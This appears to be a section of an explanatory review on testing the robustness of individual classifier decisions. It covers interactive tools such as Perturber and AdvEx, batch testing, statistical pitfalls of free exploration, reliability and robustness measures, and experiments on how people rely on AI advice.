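Researchers have built similar tools for images. Guo, Tse and colleagues mention one, VATUN, in *FGSM Explainer*. VATUN lets users blur, rotate or brighten pictures, or attack them with the fast gradient sign method, and compare the results with the originals. It shows only one model at a time, whereas Perturber and AdvEx can show two side by side.

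### Perturber

Perturber runs in a web browser and shows an image classifier a rendered 3D scene instead of a photo. Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, chose rendered scenes because the user can change one thing without changing the rest. Turning a dog's head towards the camera, for example, doesn't also change its fur, as it might in a generative editor. Because users can't load real photos, such as the clinician's, Perturber can help them understand a classifier but can't check a decision the classifier has already made.

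The scene contains a dog or a vehicle, and users can upload other 3D models. Users can vary more than 20 factors, alone or together, including camera angle, zoom, lighting, background, surface texture, colour and fine detail. They can also cut the picture into squares and shuffle them, or turn the dog's shape into a cat's while keeping its fur. Changing only the fur made the standard network classify the dog as a breed of cat, but changing only the shape did not.

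In Perturber, each press of a button runs one step of projected gradient descent to create an adversarial pattern. The first step takes about ten seconds on a powerful home computer. Perturber then lays the pattern over the picture, and the user increases its strength with a slider until the label changes. As with any adversarial sample, that strength is only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary.

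The user sees the scene alongside the five highest-scoring classes and the activity of selected units inside the network. The user can also run two versions of the network side by side. Sietzen and colleagues provide a standard version, one with adversarial training, and one trained on photos redrawn in the style of paintings.

Five machine-learning researchers tried Perturber. Four had video sessions of about an hour, and the fifth worked alone and sent a written report. Two had helped design the tool, a third joined the design work afterwards, and all three are co-authors of the paper. Their praise for the tool is therefore weak evidence of its quality, but anyone can test their guesses about the classifiers.

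Two of the researchers suspected that the adversarially trained network was unusually sensitive to backgrounds. In one scene, it gave a race car an 11% probability of being a "racer" on grass and 7% on plain green, whereas blurring the background made little difference to the standard network. They tested only one car in a handful of settings, so the result could easily have been specific to that scene.

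Sietzen and colleagues then tested the hypothesis on a different network architecture and on photographs instead of rendered scenes. They ran a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on an existing benchmark of photographs with misleading backgrounds. The standard version classified 22.3% correctly and the adversarially trained version 12.3%, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. The results were consistent with the hypothesis.

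The size of the effect is less certain. Adversarially trained networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images too, as Bunzel's figures show. Sietzen and colleagues compare the two versions only on the misleading backgrounds, so some of the ten-point gap may come from this general loss of accuracy.

Three researchers had also noticed that rotating or zooming the scene disrupted the adversarially trained network's predictions. To test rotation, Sietzen and colleagues rendered four objects from 28 viewpoints each and measured how much the scores of the top ten classes varied across viewpoints. The scores varied more for the adversarially trained network on three of the four objects. This is weaker evidence than the background test because the objects came from Perturber itself and the test measured changes in score, not changes in the predicted class.

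A researcher also guessed that the network trained on painting-like images would cope worse with blur than the standard one, but found right away that there was no such difference in the chosen scene. Sietzen and colleagues selected two guesses from these sessions to test on new material, so we don't know how many of the others would hold up.

### AdvEx

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents AdvEx, a tool for teaching people about adversarial attacks. It shows small photos in ten classes and compares two networks. In the version tested with learners, a slider offers four preset attack sizes, from no change to 0.03 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or just under 8 of 255 levels. The program computes the attacks beforehand and animates the change when the user starts one. Clicking on a photo shows the original, the added pattern, the altered photo, and the scores for all ten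 classes before and after the attack.

You and colleagues tested AdvEx on 12 people who reported some experience with machine learning but little or none with adversarial attacks. The participants took a quiz, followed a five-minute tutorial, explored the tool for up to half an hour, and took a longer quiz. The main analysis excluded two participants because they did badly on the basic questions in the first quiz. The other ten raised their average on the material AdvEx teaches from 50% to 93%. With all 12 included, the average rose from 52% to 90%.

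Scores on the basic questions hardly changed, so the participants hadn't simply become better at taking quizzes. But the study had no comparison group, and people who read only AdvEx's explanatory text, of which there is a good deal, might have learned as much. You and colleagues argue that existing tools did too little to make a fair comparison and that AdvEx is meant to supplement ordinary teaching, but neither argument rules out including a group that reads only the text. The quiz also measured what people knew about attacks, not how well they judged a classifier's answers.

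Seven experts, most of whom had taught the subject, also tried AdvEx and were enthusiastic. They noticed that it was sometimes hard to tell whether the network had misclassified a photo from the start or because of the attack, a distinction that matters for any robustness check.

### A fixed batch instead of a loop

*Robustness Toolbox* is from the AI Verify Foundation, which is based in Singapore and publishes open-source software for testing AI systems. The user supplies a model, a set of test inputs and the correct answers, starts the run and gets a report, without any exploration.

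For each image, the program adds scattered black and white pixels until the model gives a wrong answer. It then removes as much of this noise as it can while keeping the answer wrong. The report compares accuracy on the original and altered images in a bar chart, with an interpretation and recommendations. The output also includes how many images were altered and how many times the program failed to produce an altered image.

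Nobody can stop such a run at a convenient moment, and a developer can repeat it with the same settings on the next version of the model. The result is still hard to interpret, because the output fields do not include the size of the changes. Any classifier will fail if an image is noisy enough, so low accuracy after the attack could mean that tiny changes were enough or that the program needed very large ones. If a case has no altered image, the model may have been stable or the search may have been poor. AI Verify Foundation warns that it hasn't tested the method well on tabular data, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the method for the nurse's loan application.

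A fixed batch also covers only the kind of change its designers chose. Adding black and white pixels would not have led anyone to suspect that the network depends on backgrounds.

### How free exploration misleads

Suppose the clinician loads her photo of the mole into an editing tool and tries 40 changes. Each has a 5% chance of producing a misleading flip, perhaps because the software smudges the border of the mole. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one misleading flip is

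1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%, and on average she will see two. If she remembers the flips and forgets the 38 changes that did nothing, she may conclude that the classifier has a serious weakness.

Results from nearby slider settings are seldom independent. If a brightness of +10 produces a misleading flip in the classifier's decision, +11 and +12 probably will too. A user is therefore less likely to see any misleading flip than if the results were independent, but when one does occur, the flips at nearby settings will seem to confirm it.

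A user who hopes for reassurance has the opposite problem. Suppose a "benign" decision flips under 60% of the lamps in the clinic. If the clinician tries lamps at random until the answer stays "benign", she has a 40% chance of stopping after the first lamp and a 78% chance of stopping by the third. If she stops at the third, she could truthfully report that the decision held under a different lamp without mentioning the two under which it flipped.

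Some flips are meaningful no matter how many changes came before them. If the lender's classifier consistently approves the nurse's application with another valid payslip, an equally valid version of her application succeeds, even if the auditor tried 50 others first. A general claim, such as that the classifier favours one type of payslip, needs more evidence.

The remedy is to explore freely, write down the guess, and then test it on new inputs. Say the classifier's answer flipped to "melanoma" when the clinician edited a blue cloth into the background of her photo. She writes down her guess that a blue cloth beside the mole causes flips. She then plans to take ten new photos of the mole with a blue cloth and ten with a white one. She decides that the results will support her guess if the answer flips for at least three of the blue-cloth photos and for clearly fewer of the white-cloth photos.

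If the cloth has no effect and each photo still has a 5% chance of flipping, three or more of the ten will flip only about 1.2% of the time. If the cloth gives each photo a 50% chance of flipping, she has about a 95% chance of seeing at least three flips. The white cloth guards against the 5% figure being wrong. For example, if the new photos are all close to the threshold, they may flip no matter what lies beside the mole.

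She has to leave the first photo out of the count because she based the guess on it, so it would always support the guess. She should also test only a few guesses this way. If all of them are wrong, the chance that at least one reaches three flips by luck is about 4.5% with four guesses and 37% with 40.

### Choices in the design of the interface

A developer can prevent some of these mistakes:

- Limit the sliders to realistic values. Prospector greys out impossible values where it knows them, and the marker snaps back to the last possible one. Limits on single features don't prevent impossible combinations, such as a 34-year-old with 25 years in the same job, so the tool also needs rules that link the fields.
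- Show the score beside the label. A change that raises the melanoma score from 0.09 to 0.20 leaves the label at "benign", but it uses up nearly all of the margin below the threshold of 0.209. The What-If Tool displays the new score together with the size and direction of the change.
- Log every trial automatically. One flip in 40 trials means something different from one flip in two, and few people can remember how many changes they tried. Sietzen and colleagues recorded their video sessions, but someone working alone usually has no recording.
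- Keep the original input and its decision on the screen. This would have helped the experts who couldn't tell old errors from new ones in AdvEx. It also exposes gradual drift, in which each edit looks harmless next to the one before, although after 20 edits the mole has a different shape.
- Offer similar real cases for comparison. Their combinations of features occurred in practice, whereas an edited record may describe nobody. The developer should explain how the tool measures similarity, since the officer IDs in the Boston example show how much that can influence which cases appear.

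More interaction can make a tool harder to use. In an early version of the What-If Tool, moving a threshold immediately rearranged all the data points on the screen. Users found the constant movement confusing, so Wexler and colleagues replaced the points in that view with simpler tables and curves.

### A record that another person can repeat

Someone else can't check a surprising flip from a screenshot alone. The clinician's record of the cloth test could look like this, though the results here are invented.

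| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Name and version of the app, melanoma threshold of 20.9%, date and time of each submission |
| Original input | The photo file as submitted, with a benign score of 0.91 on three repeats |
| Guess | "A blue cloth beside the mole causes flips to melanoma," written before the test |
| Changes | Ten photos with a blue cloth and ten with a white one, same phone, lamp and distance |
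| Pass rule | At least three flips with the blue cloth, and clearly fewer with the white |
| Validity check | A colleague who hadn't seen the scores rejected one blurred photo, which the clinician retook before submitting any |
| Outputs | Label and score for each of the 20 photos |
| Result | Four flips in ten with the blue cloth, none in ten with the white |
| Earlier exploration | All 40 edits, with the label and score for each |

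She should keep the files themselves, because a copy pasted into a document may have a different size or compression. If software made the changes, she should also record its name, version and settings, and the random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same "random" choices. She should keep the instruction and the unedited reconstruction for a generated sample, and the full prompt and the temperature for a language model.

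Someone repeating the test should first submit the original photo to check that it still scores 0.91. The photos are medical data, so an outside auditor may need the patient's consent to receive them. Without the photos, the auditor can check the clinician's arithmetic and pass rule, but not whether the mole looked the same in all 20.

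## What a pass or a failure shows, and what to do next

Suppose the clinician photographs the mole under five lamps, as she planned, and the app labels all ten photos "benign". She might conclude that the decision is stable under these changes, that it is correct, or that she should trust the app. Each conclusion needs evidence that the previous one doesn't.

### Stability, correctness and trust

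She can claim stability without knowing what the mole is, but she needs valid changes, a realistic range of lamps and enough photos to put a useful bound on the flip rate.

To claim correctness, she needs evidence about the mole itself, such as a biopsy, or records of how often stable decisions turned out to be correct. Scher and Trügler recommend asking only whether a decision changes, partly because in some applications it is hard to tell whether the decision was correct. For example, a lender who refuses the nurse a loan never finds out whether she would have repaid it, so the lender can show that the refusal was stable but can rarely show that it was correct.

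One correct decision is far from enough to trust the app, because an app that is right about this mole could still miss every pink melanoma. The clinician would also want error rates for a representative sample of patients like hers, including each group she treats, and a procedure for checking the app again after an update.

A correct decision can also be unstable. If a harmless mole has a melanoma score of 0.20, just below the threshold of 0.209, a slightly different photo may flip the decision. A valid flip disproves the claim that the decision holds under every change tested. It also makes the decision less likely to be correct, but doesn't prove it wrong.

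### How much a result should change the estimate

How much less likely depends on how often correct and wrong decisions pass the test. In this invented example, 90% of a classifier's decisions are correct, and 95% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones pass. Out of 1,000 decisions, the results would be:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
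| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Before the test, each decision has a 90% chance of being correct. A pass raises this to 855/915, or 93.4%, and a failure lowers it to 45/85, or 52.9%. A failure is much more informative than a pass, but after a failure the decision is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The clinician would therefore have good reason to look again, but not to switch to the opposite answer.

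The rarer result always changes the estimate more, because the chances after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the original 90%. Passes are common here, so each one can raise the estimate only a little.

The asymmetry therefore reverses if most decisions fail. Suppose a much harsher test passes 20% of the correct decisions and 2% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 decisions, 182 pass, and 180 of those are correct, so a pass raises the chance that a decision is correct from 90% to 98.9%. A failure lowers it only to 88.0%. A severe distortion or an adversarial search could produce this pattern if the few decisions that pass are correct more often than the rest.

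The clinician can't work out these chances from her own ten photos. Someone has to run the same test on earlier cases with known diagnoses and count how many correct and wrong decisions pass. Wrong decisions are usually scarce, so the estimate of their pass rate is rough. If 24 out of 40 wrong decisions pass, the observed rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 43% to 75%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that a decision that fails the test is correct could be from 44% to 64%.

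The earlier cases should also resemble hers. She already knows that the app's decision was "benign" with a score of 0.91, so she should start from its accuracy on "benign" decisions with similar scores. If most failures are among low-scoring decisions, the test may add little to what she already knows from the score.

### Whether stable decisions are correct more often

Researchers have tested the link between stability and correctness by changing the training data, the input or the probabilities the classifier has learned. Only the changes to the input resemble what a user can do.

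Bosnić and Kononenko's local sensitivity analysis checks models that predict a number by changing the training data. Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues (2013) explain in *Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* that the developer adds the new case to the training data with a value slightly above or below the model's prediction, and retrains the model for each value. If the new predictions differ a lot, the original prediction depended heavily on a single training example.

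Suppose a model values a house at €300,000. The developer adds the house to the training data at €340,000, retrains the model and gets a prediction of €310,000. Adding it at €260,000 instead gives €295,000. The spread between the two new predictions is €15,000. The average shift from the original prediction, which the researchers call the local bias, is (10,000 − 5,000)/2, or €2,500. The method averages the spread and the local bias over several sizes of change.

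Bosnić and Kononenko (2010), in *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions*, summarise tests with eight kinds of model on 28 datasets. They counted an experiment as a success if the reliability estimate had a statistically significant positive correlation with the size of the prediction error. The spread succeeded in 54% of experiments with linear regression and generalized additive models, and the signed version of the local bias succeeded in 82% of those with regression trees. They single out these results, so the estimates probably did worse with other models. When they used cross-validation to choose among nine estimates, including some that don't measure sensitivity, 73% of experiments succeeded.

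A significant correlation can still be too weak to help with a single decision. With 1,000 test cases, a correlation of 0.07 would be significant but would account for only about 0.5% of the variation in the errors. *Improving Reliability Estimation for Individual Numeric Predictions* reports that a machine-learning model trained to estimate reliability did significantly better than several earlier methods.

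Classifiers need a different version, called reverse transduction. The developer labels the new case with the predicted class or another one, adds it to the training data, retrains the classifier and measures how far the class probabilities move. In *Reliable Classifications with Machine Learning*, Kukar and Kononenko tested a method of this kind with six learning algorithms on 14 problems, and report that it often more than doubled the performance of reliability estimation. Both versions require the training data and repeated retraining, so the clinician or an outside auditor normally couldn't use them.

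Test-time augmentation is much closer to the clinician's check. The developer runs the model on several altered copies of each new image, usually to average the answers, but disagreement between the answers can also serve as a warning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation with convolutional neural networks*, using networks that outlined fetal brains and brain tumours in MRI scans. Disagreement measured uncertainty better than a common alternative, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and it helped reduce confident mistakes. This supports the idea behind the clinician's check, but an outline consists of thousands of decisions about individual pixels, so the study doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses would pass her check.

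### Robustness quantification

Detavernier and De Bock change the probabilities the classifier has learned, rather than the input or the training data. Their method, robustness quantification, measures how wrong those probabilities could be before the decision would change. It applies to generative classifiers, which learn how probable each combination of class and features is.

In the simplest version, a share ε of the learned distribution may be replaced by any other distribution. The robustness of a decision is the smallest ε that could change it:

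r = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the probability of the predicted class together with the patient's features, minus the same probability for the runner-up.

Suppose a classifier has learned that the joint probability of "benign" and one patient's features is 0.03, and that of "melanoma" and the same features is 0.01. Its confidence in "benign" is 0.03/0.04, or 75%, and r is about 0.02. Another patient has a much rarer combination of features, with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0001. The confidence is again 75%, but r is only 0.0002. The second patient's result could change with an error in the learned distribution a hundredth the size of the one needed to change the first patient's, so r contains information that the confidence doesn't.

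This global version perturbs the whole distribution at once. A local version perturbs the separate parts from which the classifier builds its distribution, such as the probability of one feature within one class. *Robustness quantification*, the original paper from 2025, tested both versions on artificial data with three classes and four features. It reports that they held up better than measures of uncertainty when the classifier had only 25 to 100 training examples or when the training data came from a different distribution than the test data.

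The results on real data are less clear. Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, compared local robustness with entropy, a measure of how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy did better on eight of 14 datasets and local robustness on the other six.

In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) extended the comparison to more settings and included the plain confidence score. They ranked each classifier's decisions from least to most reliable, removed them in that order, and recorded the accuracy of the remaining decisions at every step. The average of these accuracies is higher when the ranking puts the wrong decisions first. The table compares the local measure with plain confidence, using averages calculated from their results for the 14 datasets.

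| Classifier and training data | Datasets on which local robustness beat confidence | Average with confidence | Average with local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, full training data | 8 of 14 | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| Generative forest, full training data | 12 of 14 | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Naive Bayes, 50 examples with 20% of feature values corrupted | 12 of 14 | 82.9% | 84.2% |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the features as independent within each class. For naive Bayes with full training data, local robustness did better on more datasets but had a slightly lower average, because the margins were larger where it did worse. The advantage of local robustness was clearest for generative forests, which are a probabilistic version of random forests.

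A later comparison, *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), suggests why. Detavernier and De Bock measured the robustness of decisions on 11 datasets by perturbing the classifiers' local probabilities in three ways. Of the generative forests' most confident 10% of decisions, 81.4% were correct, compared with 83.8% when only the least confident 10% were discarded, so very high confidence was a poor guide. Of the most robust 10%, at least 90.2% were correct with each of the three methods. For naive Bayes, 91.6% of the most confident 10% were correct, and 91.7% to 93.1% of the most robust 10%. One measure that requires retraining did better still on the forests, at 91.7%, but Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure overall.

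Combining robustness with uncertainty sometimes works better than using either alone. In the March 2026 comparison, Detavernier and De Bock ranked decisions by each measure and took a weighted average of the two ranks. For naive Bayes, combining an uncertainty measure with global robustness did better than either alone on eight of the 14 datasets, even though global robustness did poorly by itself. The combination with local robustness did better than either alone on only four datasets. On another five, it equalled the uncertainty measure because robustness had a weight of zero.

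These results give some reason to treat instability as a warning sign, especially if a classifier has little training data or works in a new setting. They don't supply pass rates for the clinician's test. The classifiers were small and used only features with a fixed set of possible values, and the researchers leave image classification to future work. A decision can also stay the same despite large errors in the learned probabilities, yet change under a different lamp.

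### Errors that pass every test

Some errors are stable because the classifier relies on the wrong part of the input. Suppose one hospital treats most of a region's pneumonia patients and prints a small code in the corner of its X-rays. A classifier trained on X-rays from the whole region may learn to answer "pneumonia" whenever it finds the code. If a healthy patient has an X-ray there, the classifier will wrongly answer "pneumonia", and will still do so after added noise, a small rotation or a change in brightness, because the code is still legible. The COVID-19 classifier that depended on the source of its images could have passed the same tests.

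More tests of this kind don't help. In the example of 1,000 decisions, if the same 60 wrong decisions pass every time because they depend on the code, and the same 855 correct ones pass too, the chance that a passing decision is correct stays at 93.4% however many tests the user adds. If the tests were independent, ten passes at the same pass rates would raise the chance of a correct decision from 90% to 99.9%.

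A pass can even be evidence that a decision is wrong. Suppose 95% of correct decisions pass, but 99% of wrong ones do, because the code produces very high scores. A pass would then lower the chance that the decision is correct from 90% to 89.6%, and a failure would raise it to 97.8%. This is another reason to measure the pass rates on cases with known diagnoses.

To expose the error, the tester has to change the code. She can cover it, or copy it onto a healthy patient's X-ray from another hospital. The decision should stay the same in both cases. If she doesn't know which detail to suspect, she can cover one part of the image at a time. That should reveal a dependence on a code in the corner, but not on something spread across the whole picture, such as the contrast typical of one scanner.

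### Decisions that should have changed

A classifier can also be too stable, keeping its decision when the true class has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They changed images slightly, but enough that human labellers assigned a different class. Classifiers designed to resist changes of that size kept their original answer. Some of these classifiers had valid mathematical certificates of robustness, which guaranteed the wrong answer for the altered images.

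This can happen because harmless changes and important ones can be about the same size. Brightening a whole 224-pixel photo by one level, which nobody would notice, has an L2 size of about 1.5. Making the border of a mole more ragged might change only 200 pixel values by 0.1 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, which has an L2 size of about 1.4. A classifier certified to ignore every change up to an L2 size of 1.5 would have to ignore the ragged border too.

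Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial samples made classifiers worse at noticing changes that should affect their output. A buyer who chooses the classifier with the largest certified radius could therefore get one that misses real differences between patients. To guard against this, a test plan should include some changes that ought to flip the decision or raise the score, such as a more ragged border, as well as changes that ought to have no effect.

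### What these checks can't reach

Even a well-designed check of one decision leaves several questions open:

- **Fairness across groups.** If the nurse's refusal stays the same under another name, the name didn't decide her case. The lender might still wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants from one group and 10% from another, perhaps because of their postcodes. Only a comparison of many applicants could show that.
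- **Later changes in the data.** A result from October doesn't cover a new camera in January or a different group of patients. The classifier may stay exactly the same while its inputs change.
- **Changes nobody tested.** A bound on the flip rate covers only the variation the tester sampled, and a failed adversarial search doesn't prove that no adversarial sample exists.
- **The quality of the training labels.** If dermatologists labelled the training photos by eye and often mistook a certain kind of melanoma for a harmless mole, the classifier may have learned to repeat their mistake consistently. Using the same dermatologists' labels to measure the pass rates would hide the problem, because the wrong decisions would count as correct.

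### Why a failure is still useful

Supporters of these checks can accept all of this and still point out that the checks take little effort and a failure is concrete. The clinician can run one in a few minutes with a lamp and the app she already has, without the training data, the developer's cooperation or a theory of how the classifier works. If two equally good photos of one mole get different answers, at least one of the answers is wrong, and anyone with the two files and the same version of the app can confirm it.

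The invented example also shows that a weak test can be a useful filter. If the clinic sends the 85 failed decisions for a second reading, the second reader will see 40 of the 100 errors. A random selection of 85 decisions would contain only eight or nine errors. If the second reader corrects all 40, the share of correct decisions rises from 90% to 94%.

The fairer comparison is with the 85 decisions with the lowest confidence, since the clinic can find those without an extra test. If they also contain about 40 errors, the clinic should sort by confidence and skip the extra test. The results for generative forests suggest that a stability measure can find errors that sorting by confidence misses, but those for naive Bayes suggest that the gain may be small or absent. A clinic with a few hundred biopsy results could compare the two methods on its own cases.

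However, a filter doesn't help patients when wrong decisions about them pass. The 60 remaining errors may do more harm than before if staff become less careful after a pass.

### What to do after each result

Before acting on a flip, the tester should run the original input several times to rule out random variation, and inspect the altered input blind to rule out an invalid change. If neither explains the flip, the next step depends on the kind of failure.

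| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The decision holds under every planned change | Use it as before, with all the usual safeguards |
| It flips, and the original input was poor | Retake the input |
| It flips although the input was good | Get a second reading |
| It flips, an error would be serious, and no second reading is available yet | Withhold the decision |
| The same change flips it again on fresh inputs | Report the fault |
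| The same fault appears in other cases, or may affect a whole group | Start a model-level evaluation |

**Retaking the input.** A sharper photo in better light is more useful than any number of altered copies of a bad one. The clinician should decide beforehand how many photos to take and how to combine the results. For example, she could take three and refer the patient if the score for any of them crosses the threshold.

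Whoever gives a second reading of the mole should look at it before seeing the app's answer. Another classifier can help, but if it was trained on the same photos, it may make the same mistake, so its agreement would be weak evidence.

Whether a second reading is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose that acting on a wrong decision does L times as much harm as an unnecessary second reading, and that a second reading would catch the error. The 85 failures in the example include 40 wrong decisions and 45 correct ones, so checking them all is worthwhile if 40 × L is more than 45, or L is above about 1.1. The 915 passes include 60 wrong decisions and 855 correct ones, so checking them all is worthwhile only if L is above about 14.

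The test therefore affects the choice only if L is between 1.1 and 14, because nobody needs a second reading below that range and everybody does above it. Missing a melanoma is probably far more than 14 times as harmful as an unnecessary appointment with a dermatologist. If so, the clinician shouldn't cancel a referral when the app's decision passes, but she might make the appointment more urgent when it fails.

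**Withholding the decision.** If no second reading is available yet, the clinician can treat the app's output as missing. She records that the result was unstable and relies on her own examination until she has better evidence. A delayed loan or diagnosis can also do harm, so somebody has to be responsible for following up the case.

**Reporting a fault.** A fault is worth reporting if the same valid change repeatedly moves the score in the wrong direction, or if the decision depends on something the classifier should ignore, such as the hospital code. A single flip near the threshold may be unavoidable, because every classifier has a boundary somewhere. The report should include the full record of the test, passes as well as failures, so the developer can see how common the fault is.

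**Widening the check.** If the nurse's refusal depends on which valid payslip she submits, other applicants may have the same problem. The auditor could repeat the test on the next 100 refused applications. Choosing only applications that resemble the nurse's would exaggerate the flip rate for applicants in general. If the choice of payslip would reverse 5% of refusals, a random sample of 59 refusals has about a 95% chance of containing at least one that would be reversed.

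To find out whether the fault affects one group more than another, she would need a large enough sample of applications from each. The lender would have to supply them, since an individual applicant usually can't obtain them.

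## Whether users judge AI decisions better with such checks

A robustness check can produce accurate information and still lead to worse decisions. A clinician might reject a correct answer because it changed in one test, or accept a wrong one because it stayed the same under five different lamps. Only experiments with users can establish how often this happens.

### Measuring reliance

Users over-rely on an AI when they follow its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. Experimenters can count both errors only on cases with known answers, such as moles with a biopsy result.

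In the simplest experiment, people see the AI's advice and researchers record their decisions. This doesn't show whether the advice influenced them. If a clinician and an app both mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, she appears to have followed wrong advice, even if she would have made the same mistake without it. Experimenters therefore ask for a judgement before showing the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 of them collected judgements in similar steps.

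Two measures use the cases in which the person and the AI first disagree and one of them is right. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, define them in this way:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct judgements kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

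Suppose a doctor judges 100 moles, and her initial answer differs from the app's on 40. The app is right about 30 of those, and she switches to its answer on 18, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. The app is wrong about the other ten, and she keeps her own answer on seven, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. Someone who always adopted the app's answer would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, so experimenters need both.

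Both measures leave out the cases in which the person first agreed with the AI, which is a serious gap for robustness checks. If the clinician and the app both call a melanoma benign, a changed answer from the app under different lighting may be the only thing that makes her look again. An experiment on such checks should therefore also count how often people correct a mistake they shared with the AI.

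Accuracy alone can mislead too, because participants can become more accurate while hardly improving at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. Across the conditions, for each extra percentage point of correct advice that participants followed, they overruled 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. If they had simply agreed with everything more often, they would have overruled one point less. At the observed rate, following ten points more of the correct advice still raises accuracy by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8.8, or 5.3 points.

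### Why a rise in trust is not a success

Many experimenters also ask participants how much they trust the AI. Higher trust is good only if the AI deserves it, and people often base their rating on something else. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 British radiographers examined X-rays of arms and hands before seeing the AI's heat map and diagnosis. They trusted the AI more when it agreed with what they had already found. If this pattern holds, a radiographer who mistook a harmless line for a fracture would trust an AI more for making the same mistake.

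An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles each. On their own, participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles, and their average confidence was 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. After seeing the AI's answer, they got 49.8% right, with an average confidence of 3.61. After also seeing an explanation, they got 48.8% right, and their average confidence rose to 3.81. A check that the clinician finds reassuring could have the same effect.

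### Experiments in which people altered the input

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues asked 199 people online to work out how an algorithm decides on university applicants. Each fictional applicant had 15 attributes, such as test scores, and received one of four decisions, from "strong reject" to "strong accept".

Participants used one of four interfaces. Two were interactive and let them change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision, while the other two were static and only let them browse fixed profiles. One interface of each kind also had a bar chart showing how the weighted attributes added up to the decision. A quiz then tested whether participants knew which attributes mattered and could predict how a change to an applicant would alter the decision.

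The interactive interfaces improved both the quiz results and participants' own ratings of how well they understood the algorithm, while the bar chart improved only the quiz results. Interaction helped more than the chart but took more time, and some of its benefit may have come from the extra time. Participants' trust in the algorithm did not depend on the interface or on how well they understood the algorithm.

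The quiz also suited the interactive groups, who had just practised the skill it tested. The algorithm was a linear model, in which raising a test score by ten points always changes the model's underlying score by the same amount, so a pattern learned from one applicant applies to others. That isn't true of most neural networks. In the smile classifier that Kirchler and colleagues examined, makeup raised one face's score and lowered another's.

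Cheng and colleagues measured how well participants understood the algorithm, not whether they relied on it. Participants never had to decide whether to follow it, and there was no independent right answer, because the algorithm had learned from decisions assigned by two of the researchers. The sessions with Perturber and AdvEx didn't measure reliance either.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested participants on decisions with known answers. In two of the three tasks, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would offend again. In the third, they guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Some participants saw static explanations, such as highlighted features. Others could change the input and see what the AI would then predict.

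The researchers also varied how closely the test cases resembled the AI's training data, for example by training it on older defendants and testing it on younger ones. They expected people to notice wrong predictions more easily on cases unlike the training data, where the patterns the AI has learned may no longer hold. The results for defendants partly supported this. Participants agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions on such cases, and with the AI's help they occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone. On cases similar to the training data, they did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks.

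Being able to change the input did not improve accuracy, but participants rated the AI's help as more useful in both defendant tasks. In an exploratory analysis, those who could change the input were more likely to fixate on age and race, and less likely to identify the features that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

One possible explanation is that people test their suspicions first. For example, someone who suspects that the AI relies on race might change the defendant's race, see the score change, and stop without learning that the number of earlier convictions changes it five times as much. Liu and colleagues suggest that interactive explanations may reinforce existing biases, but this result is exploratory and needs a new experiment to confirm it.

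### NHS England's trial with generated images

NHS England's *The RISE Tool* reports a small trial with assurers, the people who test software before the health service uses it. RISE starts from a list of situations that might cause trouble. A language model extends the list and writes image descriptions, from which an image generator makes pictures. The classifier labels the pictures, and the assurer explores them on an interactive map that places pictures close together if the network represents them similarly.

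The trial used a classifier that sorts photos into cats, dogs and wild animals, because volunteers without medical training could judge the pictures. The classifier had made three mistakes on 1,467 ordinary test photos. NHS England wanted to answer four questions.

| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can generative AI turn scenarios into test data? | A test set of 288 images | Yes, but with many manual steps |
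| Does an interactive tool make evaluation easier? | Five assurers tried it, found risks and called it very useful | It seems so |
| Do human labels improve the tool? | Two assurers had labels and three did not, with similar success | Too little evidence |
| Does knowing the classifier's prediction change people's judgement? | 14 volunteers labelled 148 hard images, with the prediction visible half the time | Little difference, but a larger experiment is needed |

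The assurers found faults that were not apparent from the classifier's 99.8% test accuracy. The classifier mislabelled a cat holding a tennis ball, labelled some pictures without any animal "dog", and gave different labels to two lion-like creatures that looked almost the same.

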